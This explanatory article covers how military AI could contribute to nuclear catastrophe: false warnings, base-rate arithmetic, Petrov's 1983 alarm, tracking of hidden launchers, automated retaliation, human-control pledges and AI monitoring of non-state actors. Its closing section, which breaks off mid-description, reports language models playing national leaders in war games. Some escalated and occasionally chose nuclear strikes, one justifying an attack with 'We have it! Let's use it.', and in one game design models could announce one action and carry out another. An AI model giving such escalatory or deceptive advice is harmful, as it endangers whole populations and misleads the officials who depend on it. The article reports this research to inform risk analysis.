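# Catastrophic risk from military AI and the use of AI to monitor non-state actors

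## Military AI, non-state actors and the ways they could lead to catastrophe

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, warn of attacks, plan supplies, advise commanders, choose targets and steer weapons. States and companies use similar software to look for terrorists and other dangerous people who act without government backing. Researchers who study global risks are interested in both uses because each affects the chance of a disaster that kills millions. The main fear about military AI is that it could help start or widen a war between nuclear powers. Researchers hope that monitoring will find the rare person planning mass murder before an attack, but it can also harm the people caught up in the search and damage relations with the country where the suspect lives.

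### What the terms cover

Military AI is AI that armed forces develop or use, from data analysis to weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) define it similarly in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, as AI that a state's military institutions develop or operate. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) list uses in command and control, intelligence, drones, cybersecurity, logistics, training and administrative support. They add that states disagree about where the military domain ends. Some states confine it to the battlefield. In others, soldiers also police the streets, guard borders and fight organised crime, so the army may do much of the work of finding terrorists.

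The debate about catastrophe mostly concerns decision-support systems and autonomous weapons. A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have argued over the exact wording of this definition for more than ten years. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) attribute the dispute to states' interests, since a broader definition would bring more of their weapons under any future rules.

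The UN Security Council, in *Resolution 1540* (2004), defined a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Read literally, that includes companies and charities, but the people of concern are terrorists, insurgents, armed criminal groups and lone attackers. The distinction between state and non-state actors is less clear when a government supports a group. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the example of Iran and its proxy organisations across the Middle East. After an attack, the victim's government has to decide whether to blame the group alone or also the state that may have helped it.

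A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills people on the scale of millions or does comparable lasting damage to civilisation. The exact threshold is a matter of choice. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) starts from a proposal by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which 10,000 deaths might not qualify and 10 million would. It settles on a minimum of one million deaths, occurring within anything from minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world.

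The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 140,000 and 74,000 people, together less than a quarter of this threshold. Most military uses of AI fall far below it. In the near term, Maas and colleagues expect armies to concentrate on easy gains in areas such as logistics and predictive maintenance, where a failure might strand a convoy. Software that helps to choose targets can do far more harm, because a mistaken strike may kill dozens or hundreds of people and may break the laws of war. Even so, that death toll is a thousand times or more below the threshold. Such deaths matter in their own right, but a strike is a step towards catastrophe only if it sets off something much larger.

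### Direct cause or contributor

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke organise their chapter around this gap. They ask whether military AI could kill a million people by itself, and then whether it could make some other catastrophe more likely.

Maas and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons, the form of military AI that kills, probably could not directly cause enough deaths to reach the threshold in the near future. An attacker would need enormous numbers of them, and states that want to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons. The chapter leaves some exceptions open, including drones that carry chemical or biological agents and the use of autonomous weapons for genocide or mass repression inside a country. Its production estimates date from 2019 and 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so this part of the argument is the most likely to need revision.

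The case for military AI as a contributor is stronger because nuclear war would be so destructive. According to the chapter, the American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Some climate scientists think that even 100 bombs on cities and industrial areas would put enough smoke into the atmosphere to cripple farming worldwide, and by one estimate as many as two billion people would be at risk of starvation. Other researchers dispute those models, but the direct deaths alone far exceed the threshold, so even a small change in the probability of war matters. For illustration, if some use of AI raised the chance of a war like the one planned in 1962 by a tenth of one percentage point, it would add 285,000 expected deaths, more than Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined.

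Nobody knows how large that change is. An all-out nuclear war has never happened, so analysts have to estimate its probability by combining a short record of accidents and close calls with expert judgement. The chapter describes mechanisms but does not measure how much each one adds to the risk.

AI could contribute to a nuclear catastrophe if it is used within nuclear command systems, which warn of attack, carry orders and control the weapons, in the systems that support them, or by an enemy against them. A state could let software authorise launches or draw up target lists, though few states appear interested in doing so. AI in the command system could speed up a crisis and leave leaders less time to decide. Faults could spread from supporting systems, such as the electrical grid, and forged or distorted information could reach decision-makers. An enemy could use AI to hack the command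 system or to track the submarines that carry the missiles. The danger depends on matters that have little to do with AI, such as how quickly a country's forces are set to launch and whether rivals talk to each other. Dialogue between rivals has worsened with the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads.

Some of these mechanisms would tempt a government into a deliberate first strike. Others lead to inadvertent escalation, in which one side makes a conflict more severe without intending to. Maas and colleagues call this unintentional escalation and divide it by cause. A leader may act on wrong information. People and machines may fail together, so that weapons are launched without a properly informed decision. Or, in what they call catalytic escalation, a third party may trigger a war between two others by interfering with one side's nuclear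 command system. The third party could be another state or a capable private group.

### Routes to catastrophe

Six routes come up repeatedly in arguments about military AI and small violent groups:

- False warning. Sensors, or the software that interprets them, report an attack that is not happening, and a leader with minutes to decide retaliates. The political scientist Denise Garcia (Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*) counts early warning among the places where AI could open paths to miscalculation.
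- Threatened nuclear forces. A state discourages attack by keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If AI helps a rival to find its submarines, the rival may think that a first strike would succeed, and the owner may feel pressed to fire before it loses them. The drones doing the searching need not work well. It is enough that one side believes they do.
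- Escalatory advice. A commander or minister consults a language model in a crisis, and the model recommends a harsher step than the situation calls for. Fujimoto and Benz review simulations in which such models, playing national decision-makers, escalated conflicts and occasionally chose nuclear strikes.
- Hurried targeting. AI shortens the time in which people check a target, a concern that states raised with the UN secretary-general in 2025. A wrong strike becomes a catastrophic risk if it hits a nuclear-armed state, or equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim takes it for the start of something bigger.
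- Massed autonomous weapons, which would kill directly and in very large numbers.
- Mass-casualty attacks by small groups or single people, most plausibly with a biological weapon.

False warnings, threats to a country's forces, bad advice and hurried targeting could each kill a million people only if they led to the use of nuclear weapons. These dangers also reinforce one another, since a government that fears losing its submarines has more reason to believe a warning of attack.

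The evidence on attacks by small groups is mixed. Terrorists are mostly conservative in their methods, and guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade, according to the CSIS brief. Most groups have supporters they do not want to kill, and have shown limited interest in biological weapons. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose members included numerous scientists and engineers, sought biological weapons and achieved limited weaponisation. AI can now provide some of the technical help that such a group once needed from experts. The group would still need a laboratory, materials and people with practical experience, and Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help attackers only incrementally. They still think the possible death toll justifies sustained vigilance.

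### Why states watch non-state actors

Most monitoring is meant to stop shootings and bombings rather than catastrophes, and police and intelligence agencies would do it even if biological weapons did not exist. For weapons of mass destruction, states also have a legal duty to act. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council required all countries to adopt counter-terrorism laws, and Resolution 1540 took the same approach three years later, as the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance* explains. The resolution obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, states must also have border controls and law enforcement able to "detect, deter, prevent and combat" illicit trafficking in these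 weapons.

Deterrence helps less against non-state actors than it does between governments. It works by convincing possible attackers that they would lose more than they gained by attacking. A state has cities, an army and a leadership to lose, but a person who wants society to collapse and has no followers to protect may have nothing to threaten. In that case, the authorities have to find the person or keep the materials for an attack out of reach.

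AI reduces the work of finding non-state actors. CSIS lists software that picks out suspicious purchases, unusual travel and odd financial transactions, follows vehicles in drone and satellite imagery, and searches social media for recruiters. Other systems transcribe phone calls, translate them and give the speaker a threat score. Human analysts could do these things for a few suspects, but software can do them for a whole population, and the harms of monitoring begin at that scale.

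An AI system that looks for a few attackers among millions of people has to collect information about all of them, and it will put some innocent people under suspicion. Byman and Subrahmanian warn that surveillance built for counter-terrorism could expand into political monitoring and social control, and they count the misuse of AI in the name of counter-terrorism among the greatest long-term dangers.

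Monitoring non-state actors to prevent a catastrophe could also contribute to conflict between states. Armed groups and traffickers work across borders, so a government may find a threat on another state's territory. It can share the information with that state's government and ask for an arrest. But if it distrusts the other government, or thinks that government sponsors the group, it may strike on its own, and the other state may treat the strike as an act of war. If both states have nuclear weapons, the resulting conflict could itself be catastrophic.

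### Detecting rare events

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare, because there are far more opportunities for false alarms than for real ones. This applies to missile warnings as much as to lists of suspects.

Four quantities matter. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population or period searched. The detection rate is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really what the detector seeks. They fit together as follows:

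precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Suppose that 1,000 people leave a library through an alarm gate in a day, and 10 of them carry a book they have not checked out. The gate beeps for 9 of those 10 and for one in ten of the other 990, which makes 99 false alarms. So it beeps 108 times and is right 9 times. In the formula, 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) gives a precision of about 8 per cent. The library can tolerate this because a false alarm delays a visitor by only a few seconds.

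Suppose a detector searches for 100 terrorists among 100 million people. It catches 99 of them and wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand. These figures are invented and optimistic about the detector's accuracy, but it still flags about 100,000 innocent people. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is roughly 0.1 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate or searching a smaller group in which attackers are more common would raise precision far more than catching the hundredth attacker. If one person in a thousand were an attacker, about half of the same detector's flags would be correct. This is the case for checks at a choke point, a service or supplier that an attacker would have to use.

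How accurate a monitoring system needs to be depends on what happens to the people it flags. A precision of 50 per cent, meaning that half of those flagged are real threats, might be excellent for deciding whom to telephone but indefensible for deciding whom to bomb. Nobody can properly measure the detection rate for the worst attacks, because there are too few past cases to test a system on.

### The person who approves

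Governments usually respond to the risk of machine error by keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. American defence officials have said that they will do this for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has urged all nuclear states to agree that humans will make such decisions. The requirement ensures that a person approves each action, but how well they check it depends on how much time they have, what they can see apart from the machine's output, and whether they feel free to refuse.

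Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CSIS warns that it may lead officials to defer to an algorithm even when the evidence is weak or ambiguous, and Garcia adds that real oversight shrinks as systems get faster. The bias does the most damage where precision is low. An analyst working through the hypothetical list of 100,000 suspects should overrule the software on about 999 of every 1,000 names. Some analysts will gradually start approving names they should reject, while others will learn to dismiss every name, including the correct ones.

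## The Soviet false alarm of 1983 and AI in nuclear forces

Stanislav Petrov is the usual example of a person who refused to accept a machine's output. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow where the Soviet military monitored Oko, its satellite system for detecting American missile launches. A computer there searched the satellite data for signs of a launch. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), its purpose was to give Soviet leaders a few extra minutes to decide whether to react. Shortly after midnight the computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more.

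Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. According to History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world*, the Soviet Union expected an American attack that year and was ready to retaliate immediately. Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, as the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL recounts. He correctly decided that it was a false alarm. The accepted explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flame of a missile engine.

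### What Petrov knew

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* summarises several reasons Petrov later gave for judging the alarm false. He thought the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, so an attack with five missiles made little sense. He doubted the satellites, which were new. The ground-based radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing.

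The radar would have taken several minutes to detect incoming missiles, so its empty screen was weak evidence at first and became convincing only as time passed. The argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles relied on an assumption about American strategy, not on data from the warning system. That assumption could have been wrong, since an attacker might first launch a few missiles at leaders and their communications and send the rest afterwards.

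The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* credits his decision with preventing a mistaken retaliatory attack. That is possible, but nobody can show it. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation before ordering a strike. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and their own duty officer would have told them the attack was real.

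### What a trained classifier could have done

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, here "launch" and "no launch". With enough recordings of the missile fields in different seasons and light, a modern classifier might well have learned to recognise the glare from clouds, in which case Petrov would have had no alarm to overrule. Machine learning is good at this kind of task, which is a real argument for using AI in early warning.

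Suitable training examples would be hard to find. Oko had been in service for only about a year, and the glare that night depended on an unusual alignment of the sun, the clouds and a satellite. Training data is likely to lack such a rare combination. There are no examples of real attacks, so engineers would have to use test launches and simulations. A 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) lists brittleness among the main limits of military AI. A brittle system can fail badly when conditions differ from those it was trained on, and it may also attach a high confidence score to the wrong answer.

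A classifier given only satellite images could not have inferred that five missiles were too few for a real first strike. Programmers could add a rule saying so, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it. A language model trained on books about nuclear strategy might infer this without a rule, although such models have escalated conflicts in simulations. The strategy scholar Kenneth Payne, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argues that AI's reliance on pattern recognition makes it poorly suited to tasks that require an understanding of context. He suggests that during the Cuban missile crisis, a program that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided.

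A classifier could have filtered out this false alarm if its designers had anticipated the cause, but it would have been less useful for deciding whether to believe an alarm with an unforeseen cause.

### How far to believe an alarm

Consider a warning system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives one false alarm per thousand days. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of an attack is one in a million. The precision formula then gives

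precision = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.001

An alarm on such a day is right about 0.1 per cent of the time. If the chance of an attack rises to one in a thousand per day during a crisis, the chance that an alarm is right becomes 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.000999), or about 50 per cent, even though the satellites and software are no more accurate than before.

All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true chance of a nuclear attack on any day. Leaders have to estimate it from their opinion of the enemy. If Soviet leaders in 1983 believed that an attack was a thousand times more likely than it was, they could have treated an almost worthless alarm as having an even chance of being real.

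Petrov's argument about the five missiles can be added to the same calculation. In the crisis, the alarm alone makes an attack about 50 per cent likely. If one real attack in a hundred would begin with only five missiles, and half of all false alarms would show only five, then seeing five is fifty times as likely in a false alarm as in an attack. The chance that the attack is real falls to about 2 per cent. A person with information the detector lacks can therefore improve the estimate a great deal, if that information is correct.

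Better software and extra sensors change the results as follows:

| Warning system | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right on an ordinary day | Share of alarms that are right in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 1,000 days | 0.1% | 50% |
| One sensor with better software | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% | 91% |
| Two sensors with unrelated errors, when both give an alarm | 1 in 1,000,000 days | 50% | 99.9% |
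| Two sensors that share half their errors, when both give an alarm | 1 in 2,000 days | 0.2% | 66% |

Cutting false alarms to one every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, would be a large improvement, but 99 out of 100 alarms on ordinary days would still be false, and the officer on duty might never have seen an alarm before. In a crisis, nine in ten alarms would be real, so leaders who treated an alarm as certain would accept roughly a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

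A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days. The Soviet radar was valuable for this reason. It detected objects as they rose above the horizon, so sunlight on clouds could not have triggered it.

If a single AI model interprets both the satellite images and the radar data, a fault in the model can produce a false alarm from each, even though the sensors are separate. The model may have learned to interpret both from the same unrealistic simulations of an attack, a bad software update may affect how it interprets all its data, or an enemy may find a way to deceive it. If half of the false alarms on one sensor coincide with a false alarm on the other, the pair will give a joint false alarm every 2,000 days. On an ordinary day, an alarm from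 both sensors would then be only about twice as likely to be real as an alarm from one. An officer will probably trust it far more than that, because the second alarm looks like confirmation of the first.

States can avoid much of this by having different teams build different software for each sensor and letting officers see the raw data. They would lose some of the convenience of a system that combines everything into one picture. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 roundtable where participants noted that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites could make accidental error more likely.

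### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A doubtful alarm is less dangerous if leaders can afford to wait. A country whose submarines will survive an attack can ignore the alarm and retaliate later if the attack turns out to be real. AI that finds hidden weapons would make waiting riskier. It could lead to nuclear war in the following steps:

1. A state protects part of its arsenal by hiding it, usually on submarines or on launchers that travel by road.
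2. A rival collects satellite images, drone video and underwater sound. It uses AI to search far more of this material than human analysts could.
3. The owner of the weapons learns of the search but cannot tell how well it works. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count.
4. When a crisis begins, the owner fears losing the weapons. It can disperse them, plan to use them early, or let lower-ranking officers or a computer launch them if the leadership dies.
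5. The rival sees launchers leaving their bases and thinks an attack has become more likely. It raises its own alert level, and its leaders become readier to believe an alarm.

Each of the owner's options has a drawback. Dispersing the launchers makes them harder to hit but looks like preparation for war. Launching early gives up the chance that the crisis will end peacefully. Delegating launch authority makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but it allows more people or machines to start a nuclear war by mistake.

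An attacker would need a very high success rate against each launcher to have a good chance of destroying a large mobile force. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average ten survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 37 per cent. Small arsenals are more exposed. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance against each of 20 launchers would have a 12 per cent chance of destroying them all. A country with one submarine on patrol depends on that submarine staying hidden.

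Here too, the model's results for different launchers may not be independent. It may find all of them at once if it learns to spot a detail they share, but a type of decoy that fools it in one place may go on fooling it everywhere.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was already making nuclear forces more vulnerable. More accurate weapons had made hardened silos easier to destroy, and better sensors and data processing had made hidden forces easier to find. AI strengthens their argument about hidden forces, because the amount of data people can examine has long limited the search for them.

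Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, is more sceptical. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) he argued that AI will also help the side that hides, because states can use it to plan deception and feed misleading information to an enemy's sensors. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, similarly thinks that even a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

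Geist and Fearon seem to have the stronger case on whether enough weapons would survive an attack, at least for large arsenals. The attacker has to destroy almost all of them at nearly the same moment, because the defender needs only a few left to retaliate. But the defender does not know whether its decoys work, so it might still fear losing its submarines even when the decoys are protecting them.

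AI in conventional forces can produce the same fear, because the same equipment often serves conventional and nuclear operations. The SIPRI paper calls this overlap entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite might be part of a conventional campaign, but the country that owns the satellite could take it for an attack on its nuclear forces.

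### What AI could improve

Participants at the February 2026 roundtable, more than 60 people from government, industry and research, objected to dividing opinion into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI". They identified eight uses of AI in nuclear forces:

- weapons research
- monitoring, including early warning
- decision-making
- planning
- communications
- maintenance
- managing forces
- directing forces, which at the extreme includes automated launch

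Participants thought the risks varied greatly by use. AI that predicts when a part will wear out is unlikely to start a war, while AI that advises a president during an attack could present extreme risks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests prioritizing AI for maintenance, limited monitoring, helping to verify agreements and finding weaknesses in computer security. It also warns that systems approved for these jobs may gradually be used for more sensitive ones.

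The effect of AI on early warning is harder to judge. AI could filter out glare and other natural causes of false alarms, and it could process sensor data faster, leaving leaders more time to think. But governments might instead use the time saved to respond sooner. One panellist at the roundtable argued that delay is useful because diplomats and officials can talk to the other side while a decision is pending. Where missiles have only a short distance to travel, as between India and Pakistan, leaders already have little time to decide.

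The case for AI in cybersecurity is stronger. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, name it as an area where the Pentagon is still bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The United States expects to spend nearly 1 trillion dollars over a decade to operate and modernise its nuclear forces, and AI could help to find flaws in the new software before an enemy does. The enemy can also use AI to look for these flaws, but the defender has the advantage of access to the code and can repair a flaw without anyone having to decide whether to fire a missile.

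### Perimeter and automated threats

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union went beyond early warning and built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American attack killed its leaders. According to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), Perimeter monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it could not contact the leadership, it automatically passed the authority to launch to the lower-ranking officer who operated it.

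Perimeter is therefore a precedent for automatic delegation, though an officer would still have made the final decision. That officer would have been in a worse position than Petrov, with no superior to consult and perhaps no evidence beyond the system's own readings. A false detection while a communications link was broken could have been enough to hand the decision to that officer.

Supporters of an automatic retaliation system argue that it makes a first strike pointless. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version. Another argument is that the system makes a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who know that retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This argument depends on the system almost never making a mistake, and no country could test that under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

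Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a government that uses automation to make threats. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation and break the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons. If a government could convince others that a computer would launch the weapons, its own reluctance to use them would no longer undermine the threat.

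A survey experiment tested the idea with members of the British parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened the United Kingdom and other NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

The experiment shows that the argument makes sense to politicians as well as to theorists. It cannot show what a cabinet would do in a real war, with intelligence reports and allies to consult. The respondents also learned from the scenario that the threat was automated, whereas a real government would have to take Russia's word for it. Russia could not prove the automation was real without revealing how it worked, which could help a rival disable it. Still, the result gives states a reason to automate that does not depend on poor warning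 or vulnerable submarines. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states that are losing ground may find automation especially attractive.

### How far integration has gone

No public evidence suggests that a nuclear-armed state lets AI decide on a launch, but the armed forces do use AI in work that supports such a decision. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it analyse large streams of data (Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). His predecessor said in 2024 that AI could improve deterrence and help combine conventional and nuclear capabilities.

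Analysts disagree about how quickly militaries are bringing AI into nuclear command. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, writes in its editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to do so. Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses are clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Strategic Command can make heavy use of AI for analysis without the Pentagon treating nuclear command as a priority. But "racing" is a strong word for what the public record shows about nuclear systems themselves, and the record for China and Russia is thin. One Russian example of autonomy in a nuclear system is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will operate autonomously once deployed, according to reports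 cited by SIPRI.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, argues that much of the danger lies outside command systems. AI that supports intelligence, cyber operations or conventional targeting can influence what leaders believe during a crisis. A president may keep sole authority to launch and still depend on an AI-generated assessment that nobody has time to check.

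### Promises of human control

Most nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control, though the promises differ in what they cover. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet by the Arms Control Association, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement has no legal force and no procedure for checking compliance. It covers the decision but not the warnings, intelligence and advice on which the decision depends. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such an agreement, call it a valuable first step. Its main value may be that Chinese and American officials can cite it when they ask for something more precise.

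American law deals more with carrying out a nuclear order than with preparing it. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The law makes no promise to other countries, and a later Congress can change it. In a report of May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That promise is broader because it also covers the information the president receives, but it is an undertaking by the executive, and foreign governments cannot inspect how it works in practice.

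Russia's position is less clear. In its 2026 report to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgement plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons. In 2024 it opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. That objection is correct, though it also suits a government that wants to avoid limits. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about what human control and related terms mean, even among states that support them.

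Perimeter shows why the definition matters. An officer in a bunker would have made the final decision, so the Soviet Union could truthfully have said that a human was in the loop.

At the United Nations, most countries wanted a broader commitment than the nuclear powers would accept. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. Like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind, it does not bind states, despite the word "demands", and it set up no inspections.

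The United Nations reported that a second resolution, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The American delegation objected to what it saw as a step towards a global regime with centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices. States have obligations only to the extent that they choose to take part.

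In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful if an AI system causes an incident that one side might mistake for an attack, but it does not limit which AI systems either military may install. Neither government has a way to tell whether the other's messages through the channel are true.

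Verification would be difficult even with a treaty. Under New START, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads on missiles. Under a treaty on AI, they could confirm that an officer works in a command bunker, but the state could install different software the next day. Showing inspectors the real code might also show them how to attack it.

### Safeguards that do not depend on a rival

Some measures avoid this problem because a country can take them alone and benefit even if its rivals do nothing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine nuclear and related systems for ways that accidents, mistakes or unauthorised people could lead to a launch. The United States had such a review under way when the Initiative's *Cyber Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) called for congressional oversight and the involvement of experts from outside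 government.

A review of this kind commits a government only to examine its own systems, unless a law requires it to act on the findings. Outsiders can confirm that the review took place but will rarely see the results, because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. AI also makes reviews harder, because reviewers have traditionally assumed that systems behave largely as designed and can be tested adequately. Neither assumption is safe for a model that can fail on unfamiliar data, particularly if its supplier keeps updating it. A useful review would have to examine every step from sensor to decision, including whether two apparently separate warnings come from the same model.

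Kimball proposes a binding agreement among the major nuclear powers to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak could be as simple as a physical gap between an analytical system and the equipment that transmits orders. Each country could install one for its own safety, but its rivals would have trouble confirming it was there.

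His other proposal, that states move away from plans for prompt retaliation, may do more to reduce the risk from false alarms. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India has sponsored a UN resolution on reducing nuclear danger since 1998 and supports taking weapons off high alert. If a force needs hours to launch, its officers have time to discover that an alarm is false, whether sunlight or software caused the error. Some steps, such as removing warheads from missiles and storing them elsewhere, would be easier to inspect than code. But a government that expects an enemy to find and destroy its hidden weapons before they can be readied will not agree to take them off alert.

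## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write answers to questions. Unlike the computer at Serpukhov-15, which could only report a launch, it can also suggest how to respond. Researchers have tested what such models would suggest by having them play national leaders in simulated crises. They disagree about whether the escalation in these simulations comes from the models or from the design of the games.

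### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight copies of the same model in charge of eight invented countries. Over 14 turns, each representing a day, every copy sent messages and chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran the game ten times for each combination of five models and three starting situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. They did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

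Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the neutral scenario, or slightly more than once per game on average. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and once justified an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

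*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human national-security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Over two moves, the models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness changed with the instructions, and their choices depended on whether they were asked to write out a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of a player's background and preferences.

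### Payne's tournament

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in a longer and more complicated game. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with one having the better nuclear force and the other the larger army.

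A turn worked as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
3. It announced an action and then chose one, which could be different. The opponent saw neither until the turn was over.
4. The software compared the two chosen actions. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between them.
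5. If an action was at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the software would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that took the action learned that this was an accident.

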